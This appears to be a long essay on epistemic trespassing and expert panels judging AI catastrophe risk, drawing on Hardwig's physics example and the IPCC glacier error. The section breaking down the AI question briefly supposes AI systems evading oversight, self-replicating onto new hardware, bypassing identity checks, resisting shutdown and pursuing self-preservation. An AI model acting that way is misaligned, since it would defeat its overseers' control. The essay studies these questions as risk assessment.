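# Multidisciplinary panels and division of labor as answers to experts judging AI questions outside their fields

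## Why experts join forces on questions no one field can answer

Experts from different fields usually answer a question together through panels, jointly written papers, signed statements or forecasting exercises. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), people use these methods above all for the largest question, whether AI could cause a catastrophe, because no single discipline has all the evidence. A computer scientist may know how an AI system works but not how hard it is to grow a pathogen, while a biologist may know only the latter. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field passes judgment in another without the evidence or skills that field requires. Collaboration is the standard remedy, but it does not always work. Some groups combine what their members know, while others jointly endorse a judgment that few or none of their members were competent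 to make.

### Trespassing and its remedy

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) coined the term "epistemic trespassers" for thinkers who can judge well in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack that competence. His leading example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who maintained that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the claim and found no such effect. Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, and an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer them reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser lacks the evidence, the skill, or both. He faults trespassers for holding confident opinions about another field's questions, not for looking into them.

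Pauling's case is easy to spot because he clearly left his own field. Ballantyne worries more about questions that take evidence or skills from two or more fields to answer, which he calls "hybridized". For example, working out what killed the dinosaurs takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A plainer name for these is composite questions.

An expert who notices that a question also depends on another field can learn that field, which takes years. The expert can instead answer a narrower question within their own field, or make a conditional claim that if the other field shows p is true, then q follows. Both options are honest, but they leave the original question unanswered. Ballantyne suspects that we have to trespass on other fields to answer most important questions, and says that perhaps we should "never trespass alone". He calls his remedy an easement, the term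 in property law for a right to cross someone else's land. A colleague from the other field tests the expert's answer against evidence and skills the expert lacks. If the colleague says it sounds right, the expert's view is more reasonable than before.

He leaves open how an outsider can know that a colleague represents her field's evidence fairly, and what to do if other well-qualified people in her field disagree with her. Even so, reading alone can't easily replace a colleague. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers with relevant evidence and skills almost always lack a practical sense of whom to defer to and how far, which comes from long experience in a field.

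### The AI question in parts

"Will AI cause a catastrophe this century?" combines several questions, but editors still put questions like it to individuals. For *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), the news site The Conversation asked five experts the whole question.

One route to catastrophe shows how much such a question contains. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, they write, the systems would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Add the possibility that people use AI to build weapons, and the answer breaks into parts that fall, more or less, within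 one field each. These are its component claims:

- Machine learning: will AI systems become able to carry out long plans and evade oversight, and will training leave them with goals that nobody intended?
- Computer security: could such a system copy itself onto new hardware, get past the identity checks that cloud companies run, and fend off attempts to shut it down?
- Biology: how much of the difficulty of making a biological weapon lies in knowledge, which an AI system can supply, and how much in equipment, regulated materials and practiced hands?
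- Economics: will firms hand critical work to AI systems, and will competition push them to skimp on safeguards?
- Political science: will governments race one another or hold back, and how would they react to a first serious accident?

The qualifier "more or less" is needed because, as Ballantyne points out, a sub-question can also be composite. The one about biological weapons, for example, involves how well beginners cope in a laboratory, which is a question about people as much as about microbes.

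Even if the best people in each field settled all five questions, somebody would still have to say how the answers fit together. This joining claim might be that a system that can deceive its overseers, in the hands of firms in a hurry and under governments that distrust each other, would slip out of control before anyone stopped it. Listing the parts is not enough to establish such a claim, because the parts affect one another. More capable systems are more tempting to deploy, and a frightening accident might slow everyone down or convince each government that it must get ahead. Bengio and colleagues note that even the capabilities on their own may interact in ways that researchers do not yet understand well. People have tried to assign probabilities to the steps and multiply them, with very different results.

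Possibly no field is competent on the joining claim. If so, the idea of trespassing fits poorly, because trespassing requires an owner. The economist Noah Smith raised a related objection in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*. Ballantyne had used the biologist Richard Dawkins, who writes about religion, as an example of a trespasser on the philosophy of religion. Smith asked what made philosophers the owners of that subject, when clergy and sociologists could also claim it. The same challenge applies to AI safety researchers, who have probably spent longer on the joining claim than anyone else. Time spent on a question is some evidence of competence, but it is not a track record. Still, the lack of an owner does not make everyone competent. If no field has worked out how to check a claim, that is a reason to be less confident in it, whoever makes it.

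### Three experts answering alone

A machine-learning researcher's training does not cover economics or biology, and often does not cover AI safety either. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems with quite different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. For "scalable oversight", which includes using some AI systems to supervise others, 58% gave one of those answers. These percentages are at best a rough guide to competence, because only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part, and a person can think hard about self-preservation in machines without knowing the jargon. Field also found that the experts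 least concerned about AI risk were the least familiar with such ideas. They may be less concerned because they don't know the ideas, or they may not have read about the ideas because they aren't concerned. The safety researchers in the sample, in turn, knew less about some of the harder machine-learning concepts.

Each side can therefore accuse the other of trespassing. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) discusses a common argument that safety researchers who don't write code are unqualified to judge AI risk. It counts this argument as trespassing too, because the person making it assumes that skill in one field is enough to answer a question that spans several.

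Economists also need help from other fields to predict how AI will affect jobs. According to Bengio and colleagues, many of their disputes on the subject stem from different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable work more cheaply than people can. That is largely a forecast about machine learning. Economists are qualified to say what would happen to wages if it came true, but they go beyond their expertise when they rely on earlier waves of automation to say confidently that it will or won't.

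For biologists there are numbers. The researchers behind *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) gained several capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. So far this is Ballantyne's conditional claim in action: if the other field shows p, then our risk is q. But the researchers also asked when the models would match the virologists. The median respondent said after 2030. The researchers then ran the comparison and found that the models had already done it. The specialists' "if" was a reasonable thing to ask them about, and the "when" was somebody else's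 subject. (The generalists were among the respondents too, so the biologists do not carry the blame alone.)

In a second study, however, generalists forecast more accurately than the experts whose field was nearest the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions of a randomized trial in which novices did laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The median virologist predicted success rates of 30% for the internet-only group and 40% for the group with models. Superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding record of prediction, predicted 8% and 16% and came much closer, though they too overestimated the effect of the models. The groups were small and the exact gaps are noisy. Ignorance of machine learning cannot explain the virologists' error about the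 internet-only group, which had no AI help. Perhaps people who have worked in a laboratory for years forget how badly beginners do.

### What a group can add, and what it can hide

The hope behind a panel is that each claim in its report will fall to a member who is qualified to make it, and that the others can rely on that person. In announcing their report, Bengio and colleagues described more than 100 contributing experts "representing diverse perspectives and disciplines". None of them needs to master the whole report. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, observes that scientists who write a paper together typically cannot replicate one another's work and have to take it on trust, and on some accounts a large team can know things that none of its members knows alone. If that is right, a panelist's ignorance of most of the panel's report is not in itself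 a serious failing.

A group can also launder a judgment, making it seem backed by the group's combined expertise when nobody competent made or checked it. A reader can't tell from a hundred names on the cover how many of those people could assess page 60. Summarizing the research in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning hope that contact between fields will make researchers a little more cautious. Laundering instead makes everyone surer because so many experts agree, even though each of them may be relying on the others.

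A panel can lack the expertise it needs in at least three ways. One is that it has no specialists in the subject. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, a critique of Canadian guidelines on breast-cancer screening, accuses the national task force of this. Kidney specialists chaired the breast-screening panel in 2011 and again in 2018, and the teams included no radiologist, breast surgeon, pathologist or oncologist. The critique takes the specialists' side, but panels may limit specialists' role because people who make their living from a procedure can overrate it. That is a reason to guard against their bias, but the panel still needs their knowledge.

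In other cases, the competent person takes part but has no effect. According to the same critique, content experts' main chance to contribute in the Canadian case was an emailed form. An organizer could truthfully report that the panel had consulted specialists, even if nobody who did the writing had listened to them.

Readers can overestimate the expertise behind a panel's conclusion even when everyone on the panel behaves well, and this is the hardest case to spot. Suppose a virologist joins an AI panel, corrects the pages on pathogens, and has every correction accepted. The panel then announces that AI could end civilization, or that it could not, and her name appears under that conclusion too. A reader who counts her as an expert supporter of the conclusion is mistaken, because it rests on a claim about how findings from different fields combine, which she had no special competence to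 judge.

### Five checks

Five questions help to tell a group that combines competences from one that launders a judgment.

1. Who is competent on each component claim? If a report states how easily a beginner could grow a virus, someone who knows viruses and someone who knows beginners should both have looked at the sentence.
2. Who is competent on the joining claim? A panel may have a fine biologist and a fine computer scientist, and still nobody who has studied how their two risks add up.
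3. Can review change the text? A reviewer whose comments the writers are free to ignore can warn them of a mistake but cannot stop it.
4. Is disagreement preserved? Field cites one computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% and another who thinks it effectively zero, and a lone figure halfway between would be neither man's opinion.
5. Who answers for errors? Bengio and colleagues state that the Chair has ultimate responsibility for their report, so a reader who finds a mistake at least knows whom to write to.

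### Writing, reviewing, signing, estimating

Collaborations differ in what each member does and in what their name on the work means. In some, each member writes part of a shared document. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a recent example, with chapters that range from assessing risks to building trustworthy systems. The largest such documents are assessments, in which a panel reviews what researchers know about a question to inform decision-makers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) writes them, and the United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI. Shared writing makes it fairly easy to find a competent author for each component claim, but the claim that connects them is usually left to whoever writes the summary.

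Reviewers join after others have framed the question and drafted an answer, so they contribute their expertise by objecting to the draft. Reviewing takes less time than writing, so a panel can draw on specialists who would never have time to write a chapter. How much their reviews help depends on how willing the writers are to change their minds.

Field recounts that in May 2023 many of the best-known figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Each signer endorsed the whole statement, but it was too short to set out its component claims, so a signature cannot show which of those claims the signer is competent to judge. The signatures do show that many informed people are worried, which deserves some weight.

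Experts can also give estimates, as numbers or ratings, instead of writing a shared text. In structured elicitation, organizers follow a set procedure to collect experts' judgments, often as probabilities, and combine them. The Delphi method is an old version in which participants answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts and prints some of their comments without names. Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one, but it also prevents readers from knowing whether a biologist wrote the warning about AI models built for biology.

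Pooling then turns many people's probabilities into one, for example by taking the median. This combines different people's answers to the same question, rather than answers about its component claims. If the organizers ask each participant for the chance of an AI catastrophe as a whole, each has to judge all the component claims alone, including those outside their field, and the median only summarizes these judgments. Their errors cancel out only if they point in different directions, and the virologists' forecasts suggest that a whole field can lean the same way. Organizers can instead ask each specialist about only one component claim, but then someone has to combine the answers.

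## A physics paper with 99 authors and what a group can know

Decades before anyone convened a panel on AI, particle physicists were publishing results that no single author could have established. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig built an argument on one of their papers, which had 99 authors. The team sent a beam of high-energy light into a bubble chamber, a tank of hydrogen in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and searched photographs of the tracks for short-lived "charmed" particles. They found 47 charm events, kept the 37 that passed all their tests, and used these to calculate how readily light of that energy produces charmed particles.

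William Bugg, a physicist on the team, described the work behind the paper to Hardwig. The experiment belonged to a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different regions divided the analysis, examining millions of pictures and measuring 300,000 events to isolate the 47. The West Coast group, 40 physicists and technicians, spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. These figures total about 160 person-years, not counting the other two-thirds of the analysis.

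Even with several lifetimes to do the work, a single physicist would have lacked some of the skills. All 99 authors were experimentalists, so none of them could make the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Many of the 99 authors would not even have known how a given number in their own three-and-a-half-page paper was obtained.

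### Does anyone know the result?

Hardwig's argument starts with an ordinary person, B, who relies on an expert, A. B has no evidence for a proposition p, but has good reason to think that A does. Hardwig holds that B's belief in p is rational, since otherwise most of what anyone believes in a complex culture would be irrational. But B's reason shows only that A knows what she is talking about, and adds nothing to the case for p. A chain of people who rely on one another must therefore end with somebody who has the evidence for p.

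Counting signatures can overstate the support for a paper's results. If 90 authors accept a number because nine colleagues calculated it, the case for the number rests on the work of those nine. Another author would strengthen it by redoing the calculation, not merely by agreeing.

Scientists are often in B's position toward their own colleagues. Hardwig describes how a result can then come about:

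- A knows m, and B knows n.
- C knows that A knows m, and also that if m is true, then o is true.
- D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and also that if n and o are both true, then p is true.
- E knows that D knows p.

Suppose this is the only way to establish p, and nobody who accepts p has all the evidence for it. One possibility is that D and E know p, in which case a person can know something without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it. Another is that the five of them know p as a group, and each may say "we know" but not "I know". The third is that nobody knows p. Hardwig leaves readers to choose between the first two. He puts the third in a footnote, for any "courageous enough epistemologist" who will accept that most cooperative science yields no knowledge.

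That is a good reason to reject the third answer for physics, because we are surer that charmed particles exist than we are of any definition of knowledge. It doesn't help with AI catastrophe, because we can say that no one yet knows how likely a catastrophe is without giving up an established science.

The two cases differ in another way. In the chain, C and D add knowledge of their own to what they are told. D takes n and o on trust but knows that together they imply p. Hardwig simply stipulates that D knows this. If D were only guessing, nobody in the chain would know p, however good the work of A, B and C. In the debate over AI, there may be nobody competent to do D's job.

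### Knowing by trusting

Hardwig returned to the first answer in 1991. Rolin (2015) recounts in *Values in Science* that Hardwig argued scientists rely on trust because evidence matters and there is too much of it for anyone to gather alone. Trusting a colleague's report means trusting both her competence and her honesty. Rolin adds that scientists often want some evidence of competence but tend to take honesty for granted. In a large collaboration, a physicist may trust a stranger only because a colleague vouches for him.

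Hardwig argued that checks such as replication reduce the need for this kind of trust but cannot remove it, even if penalties for fraud give scientists a self-interested reason to be honest. One practical reason, according to Rolin, is that scientists often don't replicate studies because doing so is expensive, delays other projects and may not earn a publication in a prominent journal.

Hardwig's account seems right about the charm experiment, but it is hard to follow for people who have to choose whom to trust. He concedes that a layperson can usually spot only the most obvious quacks, and must otherwise ask other experts who the good ones are. When the experts disagree, the layperson has no method for deciding, and should either suspend belief or admit to choosing on nonrational grounds. An economist on an AI panel is a layperson about machine learning. If her colleagues give her opposite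 answers about whether AI systems will learn to evade oversight, she can't decide which answer to rely on by trusting her colleagues.

### The group as the knower

Hardwig suspects that more philosophers will prefer the second answer, because it keeps the old rule that a knower must understand a claim and have the evidence for it. But it makes the knower a group instead of a person. Philosophers who accept this have to explain what makes a group a knower, and they disagree.

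Jeroen de Ridder argues in *Epistemic Dependence and Collective Scientific Knowledge* (2013) that scientists know something collectively when they depend on one another so strongly that only a collective can have the justification that knowledge requires. That describes the 99 physicists well. Members of an AI panel depend on one another at least as much, but this only explains why a justification would have to be collective and doesn't show that the panel has one.

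Alexander Bird separates a group's knowledge entirely from its members' minds. Povich's *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* defends this position and sets out its conditions. On this view, a community knows a claim if the claim is true, the relevant members can access it, and the community regularly produces claims, has mechanisms that tend to weed out false ones, and uses the rest in its actions or in further inquiry. Bird gives the example of Dr. Q., who dies with her result hidden away, so the community never knew it, although she did. Dr. N. publishes her result in a reputable journal, and after her death everyone forgets it. According to Bird, the community still knows Dr. N.'s result, because anyone could look it up.

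Jennifer Lackey objects that a group can act only through its members. If no living scientist remembers Dr. N.'s result, a community that approved a drug because it assumed the result was true would be right by luck. Since knowing something should make it rational to act on it, Lackey concludes that the community does not know the result and is only in a position to know it. Povich answers that acting on knowledge differs from happening to act in line with it. He imagines an automated system that finds Dr. N.'s paper, checks its statistics and passes the result to a second system, which recommends the drug, and then somebody clicks "approve". In his view, the community has acted on its knowledge, though no person was aware of the result.

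Povich may be right about the automated community, but Lackey's objection fits a panel that writes for governments. If nobody who drafts the summary has read the warning on page 300, the warning will not affect anyone's decision, whether or not we call it knowledge. A panel can also fall short of Bird's requirement of a mechanism that weeds out falsehoods, even if it sends each chapter to specialists. If no one reviews the summary sentence that combines the chapters, the panel could, by Bird's standard, know its separate findings without knowing its main conclusion.

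In *Modelling collective belief*, Margaret Gilbert (1987) argues that a group believes p when its members jointly commit to accepting p as a body, rather than whenever most of them believe it. On this joint acceptance account, some members may privately doubt p, but having committed, they owe it to one another not to question it in public.

Rolin makes a fair case for this, though it could enable laundering. A team has to publish a consistent paper, and voting separately on linked claims can produce contradictions. The same problem arises in step-by-step estimates of AI risk. A team can't always talk until everyone agrees, either. Rolin cites the philosopher Kent Staley on physics groups of 300 or 400 people, which are under pressure to publish new results and must sometimes settle for a compromise. She grants that joint commitment mutes dissent inside a team, but thinks this does little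 harm as long as there is enough dissent in the wider scientific community.

How well that defense applies to a panel depends on who is left outside it. The charm physicists had rivals who were free to contradict them. A worldwide panel that recruits many of the leading specialists on a subject and commits them to one position silences some of the people most able to object. Philosophers have raised a similar concern about science in general. Andersen (2017) asks to what extent whole scientific communities hold collective beliefs, and whether such beliefs slow scientific change. A panel can avoid much of the problem by publishing its members' disagreements, which is seldom done in research papers.

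A panel's joint acceptance of a claim also does not establish that the panel knows it. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) raises the concern that a commitment to do something as a body is not genuine belief. Even if it is, a group can sincerely commit itself to a claim for which it has no evidence. Gilbert's account therefore identifies only what the panel stands for.

Other philosophers attribute knowledge to individuals but hold that colleagues can extend what each of them can know. In *Pritchard's reply to commentaries on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'*, Duncan Pritchard discusses a team leader called Head, who gains knowledge through the team's work. Critics had assumed that if Head gets the credit, nobody else can. Pritchard answers that knowledge is not zero-sum, and that in principle every member of the team could gain it. This account is attractive for a team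 in which at least one person can follow how the parts fit together, but less useful for a team in which no one can.

### Who can answer for the choices made along the way

A group may know something that none of its members could defend under questioning. Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla argue that some research, which they call radically collaborative, has grown so dispersed that nobody can answer for it. Their examples are multi-site medical trials, high-energy physics and climate modeling. According to Habgood-Coote's summary of their view in *What's the Point of Authors?*, such research involves many specialists at institutions around the world and has no central standpoint from which anyone could bring all their work together.

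The argument depends on choices about method. Rolin traces the idea to the philosopher Richard Rudner, who pointed out in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on how bad it would be to wrongly accept or wrongly reject it. The charm physicists faced a small version of this choice when they threw out every decay with fewer than two charged products. A stricter test would have excluded genuine charm events, and a looser one would have let in false ones.

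Suppose such choices are made in different places. One laboratory fears false alarms and sets a strict threshold, while another fears missing a danger and sets a lenient one. A modeler in a third country combines their outputs without knowing about either decision. Each choice may have been sensible, but nobody can say how cautious the final figure is or defend its balance between the two kinds of error.

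Division of labor alone does not cause this. Habgood-Coote recounts a case that Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg use for contrast. The French engineer Gaspard de Prony employed political refugees and unemployed hairdressers to calculate mathematical tables by repeated addition and subtraction. The workers understood little of the mathematics, but Prony, perhaps with the mathematicians who helped to set up the calculations, could vouch for, defend and correct the tables. Huebner and colleagues therefore regard the tables as, in effect, the work of a single author. They find no one in Prony's position in radically collaborative research.

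In *Author TBD* (2012), Kukla argues that the large, decentralized studies considered medicine's gold standard are in an important sense unauthored. Kukla sees the ghostwriting scandals in industry-funded research as a continuation of accepted practice, and sees no easy procedural remedy.

### Contribution statements, accountability rules and guarantors

Habgood-Coote thinks this argument is half right. There may be nobody who can answer for a radically collaborative paper, but crediting the people who worked on it is simple, because one can list them all. The problem is that journals use the same list of names to assign both credit and responsibility. In 2015, physicists published a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 listed authors. Many of them had not read the paper, and quite a few had died.

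Contribution statements separate credit from the other functions of authorship. The CRediT system offers 14 roles, such as data curation, software and writing the original draft, so that readers can see who did what. Habgood-Coote objects that this leaves the question of responsibility unresolved. It also takes a lot of record-keeping, and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, doesn't track who worked on a particular paper. The objection about responsibility seems a little harsh. If a statement names the person who ran the statistical analysis, a reader who doubts the analysis at least knows whom to ask. But a reader who wants to know how the analysis bears on the conclusion can't tell whom to ask, unless the statement also assigns someone responsibility for the conclusion.

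Medical journals have gone further. The 2018 wording of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' rule requires each author to contribute substantially to the research, help draft or critically revise the text, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. By agreeing to be accountable, authors promise to make sure that someone properly investigates and resolves questions about accuracy or integrity, so a statistician need not be able to settle a question about surgery herself.

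Habgood-Coote sees a benefit in holding everyone accountable for everything, because it gives each author a reason to check the whole paper. But the checking takes a lot of their time. And if a team divides the work so that some people only collect data and others only write, no one meets all four conditions and the paper has no legitimate author. A survey of retractions from the journal *Science* by Wray and Andersen, which Habgood-Coote cites, offers some evidence that co-authors accept joint responsibility when things go wrong. Most of the notices carried every author's signature, though signing a retraction is much easier than finding the error.

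A third reply is to name a guarantor. Drummond Rennie and colleagues proposed in 1997 that medical journals replace authors with contributors and name guarantors to take responsibility for the whole paper. Habgood-Coote divides authorship further. Contributors do the work, writers compose the text, a spokesperson coordinates replies to criticism and decisions about retraction, and a guarantor gives their word that every claim is true. He applies the scheme to his own paper, with some 40 contributors and himself in the other three roles.

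Promising to vouch for a paper does not give anyone the knowledge to do so, and Habgood-Coote admits that a radically collaborative paper may have no one fit to be guarantor. The researchers could then leave the role empty, do more work until somebody qualifies, or let a collective fill it. Leaving it empty would be useful to readers, who would learn that nobody was vouching for the whole paper. Assessments rarely allow the role to be left empty. The International AI Safety Report, for instance, makes its chair ultimately responsible, which establishes who must answer for the report but not whether one person could check it.

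Habgood-Coote also considers how a group could follow the rule that one should assert only what one knows. All members could know every claim, one member could know them all, each claim could have at least one member who knows it, or the group could know the claims collectively. A multidisciplinary panel can realistically aim for at least one competent member per claim, but its conclusion is also a claim, so at least one member has to be competent to judge that too.

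### Why physics is the easier case

The 99 physicists had different specialties but a common training in one field, which an AI panel lacks, so they largely agreed on what a good measurement looks like. According to Bugg, a few people most closely involved with the data drafted the paper, the other authors corrected it, and the team then met to argue over how to analyze the data. Hardwig thinks that bias and bad faith matter less among peers, who can test one another's arguments instead of just accepting them. On an AI panel, a virologist may want a laboratory trial, an economist may want a model of how firms behave, and a safety researcher may think that a sound argument about incentives is enough. Even careful panelists can therefore disagree about whether a page has shown anything.

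Physicists can also expect somebody to check their results. The five groups searched different shares of the data for the same kind of event, so a group that misread its pictures might well have produced a count that didn't fit with the others. Outsiders would soon check the result too. Bugg thought that another team would have a considerably better technique within three years, and that the paper would no longer be of general interest within five. If the 99 had made a serious mistake, better measurements had a good chance of exposing it, whether or not anyone could say which of them had made it.

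That works because their result was a number that others could measure. Researchers can also test many component claims about AI, for example by giving novices a language model and watching them in a laboratory, and they can test forecasts about the next few years. They can't test in advance whether all the parts add up to a catastrophe this century, and waiting for the outcome would defeat the purpose of asking. Physicists can tolerate some uncertainty about who answers for a result because later experiments will correct it, but an AI panel needs someone who can answer now for its claim about how the parts combine.

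### Judging work one cannot check

Panelists still have to decide how far to rely on one another. In *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (2014), Susann Wagenknecht, who observed scientists at work, distinguishes two kinds of dependence. A scientist's dependence on a colleague is opaque if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's part herself or to assess it thoroughly. It is translucent if she has the expertise but relies on the colleague anyway, perhaps to save time, as when two particle physicists split a pile of photographs. Nearly everyone on an AI panel depends opaquely on the others most of the time, as a political scientist does when relying on a virologist.

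Opaque dependence still leaves room for some checks on a colleague. Rolin, citing Wagenknecht's study of two research groups, reports that scientists try to understand their collaborators' contributions better by questioning them and sometimes watching them work. These methods can probably reveal a colleague who dodges questions or claims more than her data allow. They would usually miss a subtle technical error because, as Wagenknecht found, the others never know the details as well as the person who runs the experiment. The methods also require time together in the same place, so panelists who know one another only from drafts and video calls have less evidence for judging one another.

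Andersen and Wagenknecht (2013), in *Epistemic dependence in interdisciplinary groups*, complain that much earlier work ignored differences in background knowledge or dealt only with cases where that knowledge conflicts. These differences can cause problems even when no one openly disagrees. If a machine-learning researcher calls a system "capable" because it passes a test, and an economist takes the word to mean that firms will buy it, each can approve the other's paragraph, and the panel will have combined claims about two different things.

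Someone with what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise might notice. Such a person has learned a field's language and ways of arguing through years of conversation with the people who do its work. Collins and Evans distinguish this from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work itself. Collins spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, without becoming one. When he and a specialist answered the same technical questions in writing, most of the physicists who compared the answers could not tell which were his.

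Someone with this fluency in two or three of the relevant fields could ask the awkward question about "capable" and would have a sense of whom to believe, which Levy and Varley say trespassers usually lack. Interactional experts therefore look like the best candidates for D's role in Hardwig's chain, and a panel would benefit from having several.

They would not be enough, though. Fluency in a single field takes years to acquire, and the AI question draws on at least five. Fluency also has to be learned from people who are already competent. An outsider can learn from gravitational-wave physicists how they tell a signal from noise, but if no field is competent on the joining claim about AI, there is nobody to learn from. Collins's success also raises a problem for panels, because people who can pass for specialists may persuade their colleagues, and themselves, that they are competent to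 judge matters they have only learned to talk about well.

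## The IPCC's false date for the Himalayan glaciers

In 2007 the IPCC published a claim that the Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035. The date was badly wrong, and some of the IPCC's own authors knew enough about glaciers to say so. Glaciologists can check a claim about melting ice, whereas there may be no field whose experts can check a claim about AI catastrophe. The case is easy to study because the IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

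### How the IPCC writes a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, 194 by 2010, but volunteer scientists write its reports, in three working groups. Working Group I assesses the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its effects and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III how to limit it. Governments agree on an outline. They and other bodies nominate authors, and the leaders of each working group choose the lead authors of its chapters. Expert reviewers comment on the first draft, then they and the governments comment on the second. Each chapter has at least two review editors, who must ensure that the authors consider the comments properly, but the lead authors decide the chapter's final text. Finally, governments approve a short Summary for Policymakers line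 by line. Drafts of the 2007 report, the IPCC's fourth, received 90,000 comments, according to the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010). The Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures at the request of the IPCC and the United Nations after the glacier error came to light.

### A paragraph that contradicts itself

The claim appeared in a short section on the Himalayan glaciers in Working Group II's chapter on Asia. IPCC (2007) said that these glaciers were receding faster than any others in the world and that, if the Earth kept warming at its current rate, the likelihood of their "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was very high. The next sentence predicted that their total area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometers by 2035, which would be a loss of 80% rather than a disappearance.

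The starting area is wrong too. One paragraph earlier, the IPCC report gives the area of the Himalayan glaciers as about three million hectares, or 30,000 square kilometers, which is close to the glaciologists' figure of about 33,000. Both figures are already below the 100,000 square kilometers to which the glaciers were predicted to shrink.

Readers can notice either problem without knowing any glaciology, but they need some to see how far off the date is. *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley, Kargel and colleagues, *Science*, 2010) pointed out that the glaciers would have to lose ice 25 times as fast between 1999 and 2035 as they had between 1960 and 1999.

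### Where the numbers came from

The two areas come from a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, who predicted that the total area of the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometers by 2350. *Drilling Down* (Banerjee and Collins, 2010) found his prediction in an April 1999 article by Mridula Chettri in the Indian environmental magazine *Down to Earth*. The article gave the year as 2035 and applied the prediction to the Himalayan glaciers.

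Chettri's article also contains the prediction that the Himalayan glaciers would vanish, which she attributed to a study by the International Commission for Snow and Ice. The study's only credited author was the Indian glaciologist Syed Iqbal Hasnain. According to Banerjee and Collins, Hasnain never published the study, and it contains nothing resembling the quotation. They suspect that Chettri took the date from an interview with him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035?* reported that Hasnain has denied giving such a date. But Skeptical Science quotes a passage in which the journalist Fred Pearce, who interviewed Hasnain for *New Scientist* the same year, wrote that Hasnain now called his comment "speculative". It is therefore unclear who first proposed the 2035 date.

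The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF rather than either magazine. WWF had taken the date from *New Scientist*, so Cogley and colleagues traced the first sentence of the paragraph back through WWF to Pearce's article. Banerjee and Collins make a better case that the chapter copied *Down to Earth*. Both sentences match Chettri's text almost word for word, and the figure of 500,000 square kilometers is not in the WWF report.

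The best evidence is a division error in the chapter's table of glacier retreat. The table lists the Pindari glacier as retreating 2,840 meters between 1845 and 1966, which averages 23.5 meters a year over 121 years. But it gives the rate as 135.2, the result of dividing by 21 instead of 121. The table in *Down to Earth* has the same wrong rate, and its eight glaciers appear in the chapter in the same arbitrary order. WWF's table has the correct rate for the Pindari. Two people could drop the same digit independently, but they would be unlikely to also choose the same glaciers and dates.

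We can only guess how the WWF report came to be cited as the source. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2010) noticed that the citation is missing from both the first and second drafts. Banerjee and Collins suggest that one author pasted the magazine's text into working notes and lost the reference. When a reviewer later complained that the section had too few references, they suggest, a second author looked for one and found a WWF report that gave the same year. They call this speculation, and no author has confirmed it.

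### What the reviewers noticed

Six experts reviewed the glacier section in the first draft, and the InterAcademy Council's committee found nothing critical in their comments. Banerjee and Collins mention one reviewer who wanted the table of retreating glaciers removed but didn't explain why. The section's writers dismissed this as an "irrelevant editorial comment" and kept the table, which contained a division error.

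The second draft drew twelve expert comments on the section, and the committee judged that two of them concerned the false claim. David Saltz, of the Desert Research Institute at Ben Gurion University, noticed that the draft said the glaciers would disappear and also that they would shrink: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors replied, "Missed to clarify this one", and left the text as it was. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University cited papers and doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west, because measurements suggested that they were growing. The authors answered that they had been "unable to get hold of" the papers and would consider them for the final version, but the published version did not use them. Other IPCC authors, in Working Group I and elsewhere in the Asia chapter, had found at least one of the papers.

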